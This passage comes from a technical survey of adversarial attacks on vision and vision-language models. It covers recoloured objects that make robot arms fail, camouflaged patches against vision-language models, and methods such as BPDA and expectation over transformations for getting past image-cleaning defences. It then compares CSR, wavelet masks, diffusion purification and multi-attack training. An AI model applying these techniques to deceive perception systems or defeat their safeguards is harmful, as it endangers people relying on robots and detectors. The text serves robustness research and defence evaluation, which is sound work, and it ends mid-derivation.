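The team argues that realness judgements depend on high frequencies and captions on middle ones. When they swapped the tasks, each kind of noise had less effect. But they had selected the high-frequency noise for its effect on realness and the mid-frequency noise for its effect on captions, so the drop could come from the frequency band or from using noise selected for the other task. Selecting fresh noise in both bands for both tasks would show which mattered. The team did not test commercial models because of their cost and usage limits.

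### What printing and cameras do to fine detail

An attacker who alters a physical object doesn't directly control the pixels the camera records. Suppose a road sign 60 cm wide spans 240 pixels of a camera's picture from five metres away, so each pixel covers 2.5 mm of the sign. From 20 metres the sign spans only 60 pixels, and each covers 1 cm. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light and one dark stripe. At that distance, stripes that repeat more often than every 2 cm therefore blend into their average or appear as a false, coarser pattern. If the model then shrinks the frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 224, the sign is only seven pixels across.

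Other steps have a similar effect. A printer builds colours from dots of a few inks and cannot match every shade, so a difference of 8 levels may disappear on paper. Lenses and movement blur the picture, and cameras often smooth and compress it. Changes in lighting can shift colours far more than a digital attack is typically allowed to.

The effect of a fine pattern also depends on the camera's exact position. In the row of eight grey pixels, the alternating pattern that raised a model's score by 64 would lower it by 64 if a camera movement shifted the pattern by one pixel. A broad pattern looks nearly the same after such a small shift.

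Attackers account for changes in angle, distance, brightness and blur with a technique called expectation over transformations. At each step they apply these changes at random and follow the average gradient. The two positions of the alternating pattern give opposite gradients, which cancel, while the gradients for a broad patch of colour mostly point in similar directions. The optimisation therefore tends towards large areas of colour, so an "adversarial texture", the pattern on an object's surface, often looks like coloured blotches rather than fine grain.

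The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes RP2, an early attack of this kind that fooled road-sign classifiers under varied real-world conditions. More recent work has turned to robots.

### Coloured objects that disrupt robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements for a robot arm. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these models by recolouring the object the robot had to handle.

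The usual simulator can draw a recoloured object but cannot compute gradients, which show how each colour affects the robot's movements. The researchers therefore drew the object with a second program that does provide gradients, and pasted the result into the simulator's picture of the scene. They gave the most weight to decisive moments, especially the grasp, because an error there tends to ruin the rest of the task.

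Tex3D also limits fine detail directly. It sets colours only at the corners of the object's surface triangles and blends them in between, so no pattern can be finer than the triangles. This restriction made the attack stronger. OpenVLA's failure rate was 88.1%, compared with 82.9% when the attack could set the colour of every surface point freely, and π0.5's was 69.3%, compared with 58.3%. The gain must come from an easier search, as it probably did for Kim and colleagues' phase attack.

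| Model | Failures without attack | Failures with random noise on the object | Failures with Tex3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

Painting the object plain red, green, yellow or blue raised failures by less than nine percentage points in every task group, so unfamiliar colours alone do not explain these results. JPEG compression, added noise, a median blur and coarser colour values each left the failure rate at about 87%, as expected of a smooth pattern. This contrasts with the effect of blurring on FRA-Attack.

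These figures come from simulation, but Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed the objects and tested them on a real robot arm with a single camera, running each task 100 times. The arm failed about 67% of the time with Tex3D objects, compared with 41% to 51% for flat printed patches and 50% to 57% for patches trained with random transformations. In simulation, Tex3D's failure rate stayed above 80% even when the researchers moved the camera or the object, so the attack was weaker in the real world. The trial shows that such a pattern can still work when it is printed and viewed through a camera, but it covers only one arm in one laboratory. The attack also needed full access to a model, though patterns made on OpenVLA still caused π0.5 to fail on 28% to 37% of simulated tasks.

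Tex3D makes a new pattern for each task. In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether one pattern could disrupt many tasks. For each model and set of ten tasks, they optimised one pattern for a plate and another for a bowl, aiming to make the robot arm move upwards. The average task success rate across all settings fell from 90.0% to 48.4%.

Their controls used random noise on the same objects to measure how much of this effect any odd-looking object would cause. Average success with the noise was about 81%, but the effect differed greatly between the two models. With noise on the bowl, OpenVLA's success on one set of tasks fell from 77% to 53%, while π0.5's fell from 99% to 98%. The optimised bowl patterns reduced success to 25% for OpenVLA and 40% for π0.5.

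In the setting where OpenVLA failed most, its average movement shifted slightly downwards, although the attack was meant to push the arm upwards. π0.5's movement did shift upwards on all ten tasks in that set. With a pattern on the plate, π0.5 completed 33% of tasks when the attack pushed the arm up and 91% when it pushed down, probably because reaching for an object already involves moving down. Patterns made on π0.5 cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, but patterns made on OpenVLA left π0.5's success rate at 92% or higher.

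Dai and colleagues tested UniTexture only in simulation. Unlike Tex3D, it sets the colour of every point on the surface separately and does not limit how much the colours change. Its patterns could therefore contain detail that a printer or camera would lose, and only a physical trial would show how much of its effect depends on that detail.

### A patch matched to its surroundings

A printed patch is easier to make than a recoloured object, but it tends to stand out. *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, 2026) describes a patch designed to blend in, with constraints on both its pixels and its frequencies. The patch starts as a picture of something natural. The pixel constraint pushes it to be statistically similar to the areas next to it. The frequency constraint keeps its cosine coefficients close to those of the area it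 covers, and makes it lose detail under compression in the same way as the rest of the picture. This should make the patch harder to find and remove with filtering defences, such as a recent one based on wavelets.

The constraint does not push the patch towards low frequencies. A patch on a brick wall may keep fine detail because the wall has it too. A separate part of the method makes the patch robust to cameras by varying the lighting, rotating the patch by up to 30 degrees, resizing and bending it, and shifting the background to imitate camera movement.

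The attack only queries the target model. It tries small random changes to the patch and moves in the average direction of those that bring the answer closer to the attacker's text. Liu and colleagues tested it on four older open models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, with "I don't know" as the attacker's text. Exact-match scores ranged from 84.5% to 90.1%, 2 to 13 percentage points above the best rival in each setting.

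Those scores are for digital pictures. The paper also reports physical experiments, but a high digital score does not predict how often a printed patch will work at a given distance. "I don't know" may also be an easy target, because it is a plausible answer to almost any question and does not require the model to identify something that isn't there. A harder test would be to make a current commercial model name a specific wrong object, with the patch printed and photographed from several distances.

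## Defence trials: filtering and repairing fine detail

Blurring stopped most of FRA-Attack's images but hardly affected Tex3D's recoloured objects. Defences that filter or repair an image assume that the attack depends on fine detail and that the correct answer does not. They usually need no retraining, so a company can put one in front of an existing model. Attackers who know about such a defence have often found a way around it, so trial results depend heavily on what the attacker knew about the defence.

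### JPEG compression and low-pass filters

JPEG compression was an early defence and easy to add. It rounds the strength of each cosine pattern in a block of pixels to a multiple of a step size, and the step is larger for finer patterns. Suppose the step for one fine pattern is 40. If the pattern has a strength of 5 in the original block and an attack raises it to 15, JPEG rounds both values to 0, which removes the attack's change.

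A Fourier filter removes fine detail more directly. Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019) put one in front of a ResNet-18 in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*. The filter keeps every wave with up to r cycles along each axis and deletes the rest. They found that most of a clean image's energy is at low frequencies, while the energy of PGD perturbations is spread almost evenly across frequencies, as Yin and colleagues had found for a standard CIFAR-10 network. A filter that keeps half the frequency range along each axis keeps a quarter of the waves, so it removes about three-quarters of an evenly spread perturbation's energy and halves its ℓ2 size, while the picture loses little.

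The filter was entered in a 2019 Alibaba competition that used product photographs in 110 classes. For each image, a defence scored the ℓ2 size of the perturbation if it classified the image correctly, and zero otherwise.

| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 10.0 |
| Filter | 15.0 |
| Filter and adversarial training | 19.1 |
| Several such networks with different filters | 19.8 |

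The last entry came fifth, and the winner scored 20.1. But the competition used only black-box attacks, so no attacker computed perturbations through the filter. The filter's lead over adversarial training may not hold against an attacker with full access. Strengthening the filter also lowered accuracy on clean images.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* replaced a network's first layers with a fixed cosine transform, so that the remaining layers received frequency coefficients. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet modified this way kept 58.4% accuracy against pixel-space PGD with a budget of 0.003 (less than one level out of 255), compared with 19.6% for the ordinary version. Accuracy fell to zero when PGD changed the cosine coefficients instead, but that attack had a much looser budget, since changing every coefficient by 0.003 of its range can move a pixel by up to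 31 levels.

### Detection from spectra

Some defences try to detect altered images instead of cleaning every image. The same paper's detector caught every image altered by the paper's frequency attack, using the distribution of the cosine coefficients. In clean images these values cluster around zero, while the attack produced two extra peaks at the limits of its changes. An attacker who knew about the detector could avoid these peaks by varying the size of the changes.

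A detector can also be used to select which images to repair. In *DAD*, Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) trained a detector on a classifier's outputs and adapted it to new data without labels. When the detector flags an image, their method keeps only the low frequencies, with a cut-off chosen separately for each image. A higher cut-off preserves more of the object but also more of the perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the detector caught 91.4% of altered images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 37.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points. The 37.4% is close to the peak accuracy of about 40% that Chen, Yang and colleagues found when they filtered adversarial images.

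In both cases the attack was not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who faces a detector needs an image that fools the classifier and that the detector classifies as normal. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) presents a form of PGD for this purpose.

### How attackers get gradients through a defence

An adaptive attack can include a blur when it computes gradients, but JPEG is harder to include because it rounds. In the earlier example, raising the pattern's strength from 15 to 15.1 still gives 0 after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction.

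Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that many defences worked only because they hid the gradient in some such way. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of f(g(x)). A cleaning step is supposed to leave an image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues therefore run the real cleaning step forwards, but treat it as if it had changed nothing when they compute the gradient:

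∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose the gradient at the compressed image indicates that strengthening the fine pattern would raise the loss. The attack raises the pattern's strength in the uncompressed image from 5 to 9, 13 and then 17, but JPEG still rounds it to 0. The next step raises it to 21, which JPEG rounds to 40. The clean image's value of 5 rounds to 0, so compression has turned a change of 16 into a change of 40.

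Some other defences transform the image at random, so the attacker uses expectation over transformations, the averaging technique from attacks on physical objects. Others clean the image through a long series of calculations, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can then search over different variables, chosen so that they always produce images the cleaning step does not change.

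Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. One defence, a set of image transformations for ImageNet, fell to 0% accuracy at a typical change of about 1.3 levels out of 255. *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), a blog post summarising the paper, lists JPEG compression, cropping and coarser colour values among these transformations. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which used adversarial training and did not rely on hidden gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

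The paper also lists signs that an attack has failed to test a defence properly. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Success may also fail to rise with the budget, or fall short of 100% when the budget is unlimited. Athalye and colleagues point out that breaking a defence takes only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that no attack succeeds. For this reason, researchers now expect a new defence to be tested against adaptive attacks.

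A defence can also fail against a non-adaptive attack if the perturbation survives the cleaning. JPEG compression made little difference to FRA-Attack, and Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations mostly survived the cleaning steps of the 2017 competition defences.

### How CLIP responds to a low-pass filter

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (ICML 2026) uses a filter differently. It defends CLIP, which turns an image and each candidate caption into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP picks the caption whose embedding points in the direction closest to the image's. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, and is 1 when they are identical.

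The researchers compared the embeddings of 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after low-pass filters of increasing strength. The embeddings of clean images and of images with random noise of up to 4/255 stayed similar even under strong filtering. For images altered by PGD or AutoAttack, the similarity dropped abruptly as the filter removed the middle and high frequencies, even at a budget of 1/255. Random noise also contains fine detail, so the drop must come from how the attack computes its changes.

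They then confined PGD to one frequency band at a time. Low-frequency attacks needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255, and at that size they left visible wavy patterns. The comparison on Qwen3-VL could not have revealed a difference like this because it used only one budget, 8/255.

The paper attributes the difference to CLIP's gradients. In four versions of CLIP, between 89% and 95% of the gradient's energy lay at middle and high frequencies, where most of an image's waves also lie. If "low" means up to 30 cycles per image, as in the paper's example of a low band, that band covers about 6% of the waves in a 224-pixel image and holds around 10% of the gradient's energy. The gradient would then have about twice as much energy per wave at low frequencies. High frequencies would still favour the attacker, because there are so many of them to use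 at once.

The measured budget ratio was eight, whereas the first-order rule for ℓ2 budgets gives about three for such a split. The rule is only a rough guide here because the experiment used an ℓ∞ budget and fairly large changes.

### Pulling the image back

The defence, CSR for short, works in four steps:

1. Filter the image and compare CLIP's embeddings of the two versions. If their similarity is at least 0.85, pass the original image on unchanged.
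2. Otherwise, look for a small change δ to the image that maximises sim(x + δ, x_low) − λ · sim(x + δ, x). Here x is the image as received, x_low is its filtered version, sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and λ sets the weight of the second term.
3. Take three PGD steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 4/255.
4. Pass on the version with the highest value of this objective.

The first term pulls the image towards its filtered version, and the second pushes it away from the embedding the attacker produced. Filtering also removes detail that CLIP needs to tell similar classes apart, so CSR doesn't simply use the filtered image. On six datasets of everyday objects, accuracy under attack was 51.6% with the first term alone, 44.7% with the second alone, and 69.8% with both.

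Averaged over 16 datasets, CSR raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from about 1% to 58.1%, while a plain low-pass filter reached 34.5%. CSR's clean accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 63.6% for undefended CLIP. Its first step separated clean from attacked images well, with an area under the detection curve above 0.95 on every dataset shown, meaning that it rated the attacked image as more suspicious in over 95% of random clean–attacked pairs. CSR takes 4.2 milliseconds to process a clean image, compared with 3.4 without the defence, and about 26 to process an attacked one.

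The next table gives results for AutoAttack at 4/255. FARE is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples, and R-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image.

| Datasets | CLIP, clean | CLIP, attacked | FARE, attacked | R-TPT, attacked | CSR, clean | CSR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (6) | 79.4% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 28.4% | 78.7% | 66.4% |
| Similar classes, such as pet breeds (4) | 76.2% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 42.8% | 74.8% | 60.3% |
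| Scenes (2) | 40.3% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 39.8% | 34.2% |
| Specialised, such as satellite images (4) | 39.2% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

The paper reports 66.4% as the average, but that figure covers only the first group. Over all 16 datasets, CSR averages about 52% and FARE about 48%. FARE's main disadvantage is on clean images, where its accuracy is 11 to 15 percentage points below CSR's.

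### An attacker who did not know about the defence

The appendices to *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* give the loss function of each attack on CLIP. These losses all use CLIP's ordinary image encoder and leave out the filter test and the repair. The attacker therefore had full access to CLIP but no knowledge of the defence. The paper uses "AutoAttack" to mean only Auto-PGD, without the other attacks in the set.

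The results show the signs that Athalye and colleagues warned about. On the everyday-object datasets, CSR's accuracy was higher under PGD at 4/255 (78.0%) than under a shorter run at 1/255 (69.8%). On three of the four groups, it was higher under the stronger attack than on clean images. The fine-tuned models show the same sign. TeCoA, another fine-tuned CLIP, correctly classified 5.2% of clean aircraft photographs and 7.9% of attacked ones. An attack computed on TeCoA itself should not raise its accuracy, so the researchers probably computed all the attacks on plain CLIP.

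The researchers suggest that the perturbation contains information about the correct answer. An ordinary attack uses the correct label to push the image's embedding away from the correct caption, so moving the embedding away from its attacked position tends to bring it back towards that caption.

Their ImageNet tests with other attack goals support this. When the attack pushed the embedding away from the correct caption, CSR kept 60.1% accuracy and FARE 45.9%. When it aimed at a specific wrong class, CSR kept 45.0% and FARE 46.3%. When it used no labels and only tried to change the embedding, CSR kept 47.6% and FARE 46.0%. CSR's lead over FARE therefore depends largely on attacks that reveal the correct answer.

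An adaptive attacker could first target the filter test by adding a loss term that rewards similarity between the image and its filtered version. This might keep the similarity above 0.85, in which case CSR would pass the image on unchanged. The band measurements suggest that this would require a larger budget, but the attack need not be confined to low frequencies, so the budget needed could be well below 16/255. The attacker could also compute gradients through the three repair steps, or approximate them with BPDA. Nobody has reported testing either attack on CSR. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which proposes another defence for CLIP, describes existing test-time defences in general as still susceptible to attacks designed to circumvent them.

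The evidence for CSR is stronger when the attacker is unlikely to know about it. The researchers used other models to create altered images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then tested them on Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. CSR raised its captioning accuracy from 18% to 57%. On LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, accuracy rose from 21.3% to 64.3% for captions and from 22.6% to 65.6% for questions about images. A commercial service that keeps its processing secret is in a similar position, at least until attackers learn about that processing by sending queries.

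CSR repairs images selectively, but always with the same budget. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) argues that a fixed correction is a basic weakness, because the defender doesn't know how strong an attack will be. It found that the accuracy of representative CLIP defences fell sharply as attacks grew stronger. Its method sets the strength of the correction according to how CLIP responds to each image.

### Patches and colour changes

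The CSR paper also tests two attacks that do not fit its assumption about fine detail. One places a 32 × 32-pixel adversarial patch in a corner of the image, covering about 2% of a 224 × 224-pixel picture. The other changes the colours of the whole image with separate curves for red, green and blue, much like the curves attacks described earlier.

| Defence | Clean | Patch | Colour curves |
|---|---|---|---|
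| None | 63.9% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| TTC, an earlier test-time defence | 40.9% | 30.0% | 6.4% |
| CSR | 62.5% | 57.3% | 3.7% |

The filter weakens the small patch, so the filtered image is still a good guide to the right answer. But it leaves the colour change in place, just as averaging left the uniform +8 in the row of grey pixels. The filtered image is as misleading as the original, so pulling towards it cannot help. The two embeddings may also be so similar that the image passes the first test. A stronger filter would have the same problem, because it would still keep the broad colours.

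### Wavelet masks for printed patterns

Printed patterns often have strong contrasts, which a defender can look for. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) defend person detectors. Attackers try to hide a person from these detectors with a printed patch or an adversarial texture, which here means a pattern that covers the person's clothes.

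The defence converts the picture to greyscale and applies the Haar wavelet transform at up to three scales. It then blurs the original picture wherever neighbouring areas differ by more than a threshold. A misplaced blur does little harm if it only removes the print from a T-shirt, but at coarse scales the defence might blur a whole distant person. It therefore runs the detector on four versions of the picture, one unblurred and three blurred using one, two or three scales, and merges the results.

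An attacker can evade the masks by using weaker contrasts, so the researchers combined the masks with a detector adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255. They measured average precision, the single-class version of the score used for *NumbOD*. Each figure in the table comes from an attack designed against the defence being tested.

| Faster R-CNN with | No attack | Patch on cardboard | Patch on T-shirt | Repeating print | Camouflage print |
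|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wavelet masks | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial training and a JPEG-based filter | 89.9 | 52.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 39.2 |
| Adversarial training and wavelet masks | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The JPEG-based filter made the adversarially trained detector slightly worse in every column. The attack on it used BPDA, treating the filter as if it changed nothing. Replacing the wavelets with a Fourier or cosine transform of the whole picture, which cannot show where the patch is, removed the benefit and left a score of about 55 against the cardboard patch.

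Unlike the tests of CSR, these included three attacks aimed at the new defence. One computed gradients through the blur and the detector, one added a penalty for strong wavelet differences, and one limited the pattern's contrast so that the masks would never appear. The contrast-limited attack was the most effective against the masks alone in the cardboard test, where they scored 58.8. The combined defence still scored 92.7 against it, although the contrast limit lets each value move about 22 levels either side of mid-grey and adversarial training used only 8, a gap that an attacker might have exploited. The penalty attack was the most effective against the combined defence, which scored 88.0.

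To justify the combination, Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that small pixel changes produce small wavelet differences. They then conclude that small wavelet differences imply small pixel changes, which does not follow. A large patch of plain bright red has no wavelet differences inside it, however much it changes the original colour. Red and green stripes that convert to the same shade of grey would also escape the masks. The attack with the penalty could in principle produce such patterns, but none of the three attacks was designed to find them.

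The defence also helped less on some other detectors. With YOLOv8, it averaged 57.8 over the four printed attacks, compared with 53.1 for the best earlier defence, though the earlier defence did better against camouflage clothing.

The physical evidence consists of videos of people wearing the two kinds of adversarial clothing. The undefended detector scored 0.2 and 5.9 on them, and the combined defence scored 100 on both. But the clothes were designed to fool undefended detectors, and adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100. The videos are therefore weak evidence that the masks help, or that they would work against clothes designed to defeat them.

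### Rebuilding fine detail with a diffusion model

A generative model can replace the fine detail that a filter would remove. A diffusion model creates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To purify an attacked image, a defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation and then lets the model remove the noise. In one comparison on ImageNet, raising the noise setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy under attack from 40.6% to 48.2%. Raising it to 0.4 reduced accuracy under attack to 41.7% and accuracy on clean images from 72.9% to 61.7%, because the noise had destroyed too much of the picture.

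Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, try to keep the parts that the attack has damaged least. They measured how much pixel-space attacks changed each amplitude and phase, and found that the damage grew with frequency. Their method, FreqPure, adds noise as before. At each step of removing it, FreqPure does the following:

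1. Estimate the clean image and split it into amplitudes and phases.
2. Replace its low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked image.
3. Move its low-frequency phases to within a set distance of the attacked image's phases. Copying them exactly would bring back part of the perturbation, because the attack changes phases at every frequency.
4. Keep the model's own high frequencies, rebuild the image and continue.

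The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The adversarially trained network is the strongest one of the same architecture in the comparison.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.5% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Earlier diffusion purification | 90.1% | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| FreqPure | 92.2% | 59.4% | 77.4% |

FreqPure has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, and its two frequency steps account for about six percentage points of that. But a defence is no more robust than its result against the strongest attack, so FreqPure's robust accuracy is at most 59.4%, below the adversarially trained network's 63.4%. Under a third attack, which used BPDA, FreqPure's accuracy was 89.1%. Its measured accuracy thus varied by about 30 points depending on how the attacker approximated the gradient, and a better approximation might lower it further.

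On ImageNet at 4/255, FreqPure kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 tested. Pei and colleagues attacked the defence itself and averaged over its random noise, which is a much harder test than the one used on CSR. But they used a simplified version of the denoising process to get gradients, and they acknowledge that such defences are hard to evaluate because gradients are difficult to compute quickly and accurately. The large lead on ImageNet could therefore come partly from a weak attack.

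Later work has built on this approach. *MANI-Pure* (2025) keeps FreqPure's denoising steps but adjusts the noise added before them according to the strength of different frequencies. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies diffusion purification to amplitude and phase attacks as well as pixel-space ones.

FreqPure probably shares CSR's weakness because it also relies on low frequencies. The lowest frequency is the average level of each colour channel, and FreqPure copies its amplitude from the attacked image at every step, so a tint across the whole image should survive. A smooth warp mainly changes phases, and FreqPure keeps the low-frequency phases close to those of the warped image. Pei and colleagues tested neither kind of attack.

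## Defence trials: training against several kinds of attack

CSR failed against colour changes because it relies on an image's low frequencies. Adversarial training doesn't depend on particular frequencies being safe, but it mainly protects against the attacks used in training. Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained on pixel changes, kept only 8.4% accuracy against hue shifts. Researchers have therefore trained single networks against several kinds of attack, but have often found that robustness to one kind reduces robustness to another.

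### Average and worst-case training

As a formula, the min-max problem behind ordinary adversarial training is:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with label y, S for the set of allowed perturbations, L for the loss, and E for the average over the training images.

A designer who trains a model against several attacks has to decide how to combine their losses. Average training minimises the mean loss over all the attacks, while worst-case training minimises the largest loss for each image. Suppose an image has a loss of 2.0 under a pixel-space attack and 0.4 under a rotation. Average training minimises the mean, 1.2, so both attacks influence the weights. Worst-case training uses only the pixel-space attack until the rotation produces the higher loss. Worst-case training therefore matches an attacker who picks the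 most damaging attack for each image. Researchers call accuracy against such an attacker "union accuracy".

Both methods run every attack on every training image, so the computation needed grows with the number of attacks. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, put it at four times that of adversarial training against one attack, which already takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. They reduce the computation by drawing one attack at random for each batch of images.

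### How two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to pixel changes conflicts with robustness to rotations and shifts in a simple statistical model. Each image in this model has one strong feature, close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features that lean slightly towards the correct sign.

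Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature, with a value of about 1 in the correct direction, and 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.2 in that direction and a standard deviation of 1. The weak features' sum has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign gives the correct class about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every feature by 0.4 changes that mean to −20, and the sum now usually gives the wrong class. The same attack only reduces the strong feature to about 0.6, so a classifier that resists it must rely on the strong feature. A rotation or shift changes no values, but it can move the strong feature to a place where the classifier expects a weak one, so resisting it requires the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh showed that as the number of possible positions grows, no classifier can do much better than guessing on average over the two attacks.

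The conflict was milder in real networks. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on ℓ∞ perturbations (with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10) and on rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives union accuracy in every row but the last.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, average loss | 82.9% | 65.2% |
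| Both, worst-case loss | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| Both, worst-case loss, under a mixed attack | 62.6% | 56.0% |

If there were no conflict, one network could have matched the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks alone, which was 91.4% on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10. Joint training therefore lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points.

The mixed attack in the last row splits its budget between rotation and pixel changes, for example by using half the permitted amount of each. It lowered accuracy much more than letting the attacker choose either one at full strength. By contrast, mixing two kinds of pixel noise, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 3 points. A network can therefore resist rotations and pixel changes separately and still be vulnerable to a combination of smaller ones.

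Joint training can also hide gradients unintentionally. When Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, the networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The gradient is zero below that threshold, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training failed and the networks seemed robust. Attacks that need no gradients reduced the networks' accuracy to about 50%.

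### Warps and pixel changes in a single attack

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, trained networks on images that had been both warped and perturbed:

x′ = T(x, ω) + δ

The function T warps the image by the displacements ω, and δ changes the pixel values by up to 8 levels. On CIFAR-10, each pixel may move by at most 0.3 pixels, though even that can matter at a sharp edge.

Each step of the attack updates the displacements, runs the network again on the warped image, and then updates the pixel changes. The second run helps because the best pixel changes depend on the warp. When training used a single run for both updates, the network kept 23.8% accuracy against the joint attack, compared with 53.1% for the full method.

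These are the results for CIFAR-10 networks, with attacks of several steps or only one during training:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Warps | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes, several steps | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warps, several steps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both, several steps | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Pixel changes, one step | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
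| Warps, one step | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| Both, one step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

With one-step training, the joint network beat each specialised network at its own task. Zhang and Wang concluded that pixel changes and warps partly overlap, so training on one helps against the other. This is compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's findings, because a 0.3-pixel warp resembles a small pixel change much more than a 30-degree rotation does.

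The one-step results are probably too high. When PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 20, the joint network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. The variant that used a single run classified 91.8% of clean images correctly but 95.5% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method, another sign of a weak attack. The networks trained with several steps show a more familiar trade-off, in which joint training improved accuracy against PGD and the combined attack but lowered accuracy on clean images and did worse against warps than training on warps alone.

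### MNG and RAMP

Two later methods try to reduce these trade-offs, and the tests of TaFD used both as baselines. MNG, from Madaan and colleagues, trains a second network to add noise to the training images. At each step, it makes a trial update of the classifier on the noisy images, then adjusts the noise generator so that the trial classifier does better on attacked images. It then makes the real update, with a penalty if the classifier's predictions differ across the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image.

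Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, dealt only with pixel changes under different norms. They found that a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks loses much of its robustness to them after a single pass of training on ℓ1 attacks. RAMP therefore takes the images that the network still classifies correctly under one attack and trains it to make similar predictions for them under the other. It also compares the weight updates from ordinary and adversarial training, and adds the useful part of the ordinary update to the adversarial one.

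On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with RAMP had a union accuracy of 44.6% over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 44.0% for worst-case training and 40.1% for average training. A larger RAMP network outperformed one trained only on ℓ∞ attacks when tested on two attacks that neither had seen, scoring 60.3% to 56.6% on elastic warps and 56.1% to 33.4% on JPEG perturbations. It did slightly worse on adversarial fog, scoring 40.5% to 44.7%, which fits the low-frequency weakness that adversarial training tends to leave.

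### The cost of ignoring colour

TaFD (threat-aware frequency decoupling) is a June 2026 defence against pixel, colour and other semantic attacks. Xie and colleagues motivate it with a theorem about the gradient g of the loss at a given image. A pixel-space attack with a small ℓ2 budget ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖, so a robust network needs a small gradient. A colour attack can change the image only along a set of directions V, such as those that tint the whole picture. For small colour changes to leave the loss unchanged, g must be perpendicular to every direction in V.

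The network must also respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. The theorem represents this difference as a direction u and requires the gradient g to satisfy g · u ≥ C, where C is a positive margin. The question is then how short g can be.

Without the colour condition, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

C ≤ g · u ≤ ‖g‖ ‖u‖, so ‖g‖ ≥ C / ‖u‖

The gradient reaches this minimum when it points along u. Now suppose that g is at right angles to V. For any direction z in V, g · z = 0, so subtracting z from u changes nothing:

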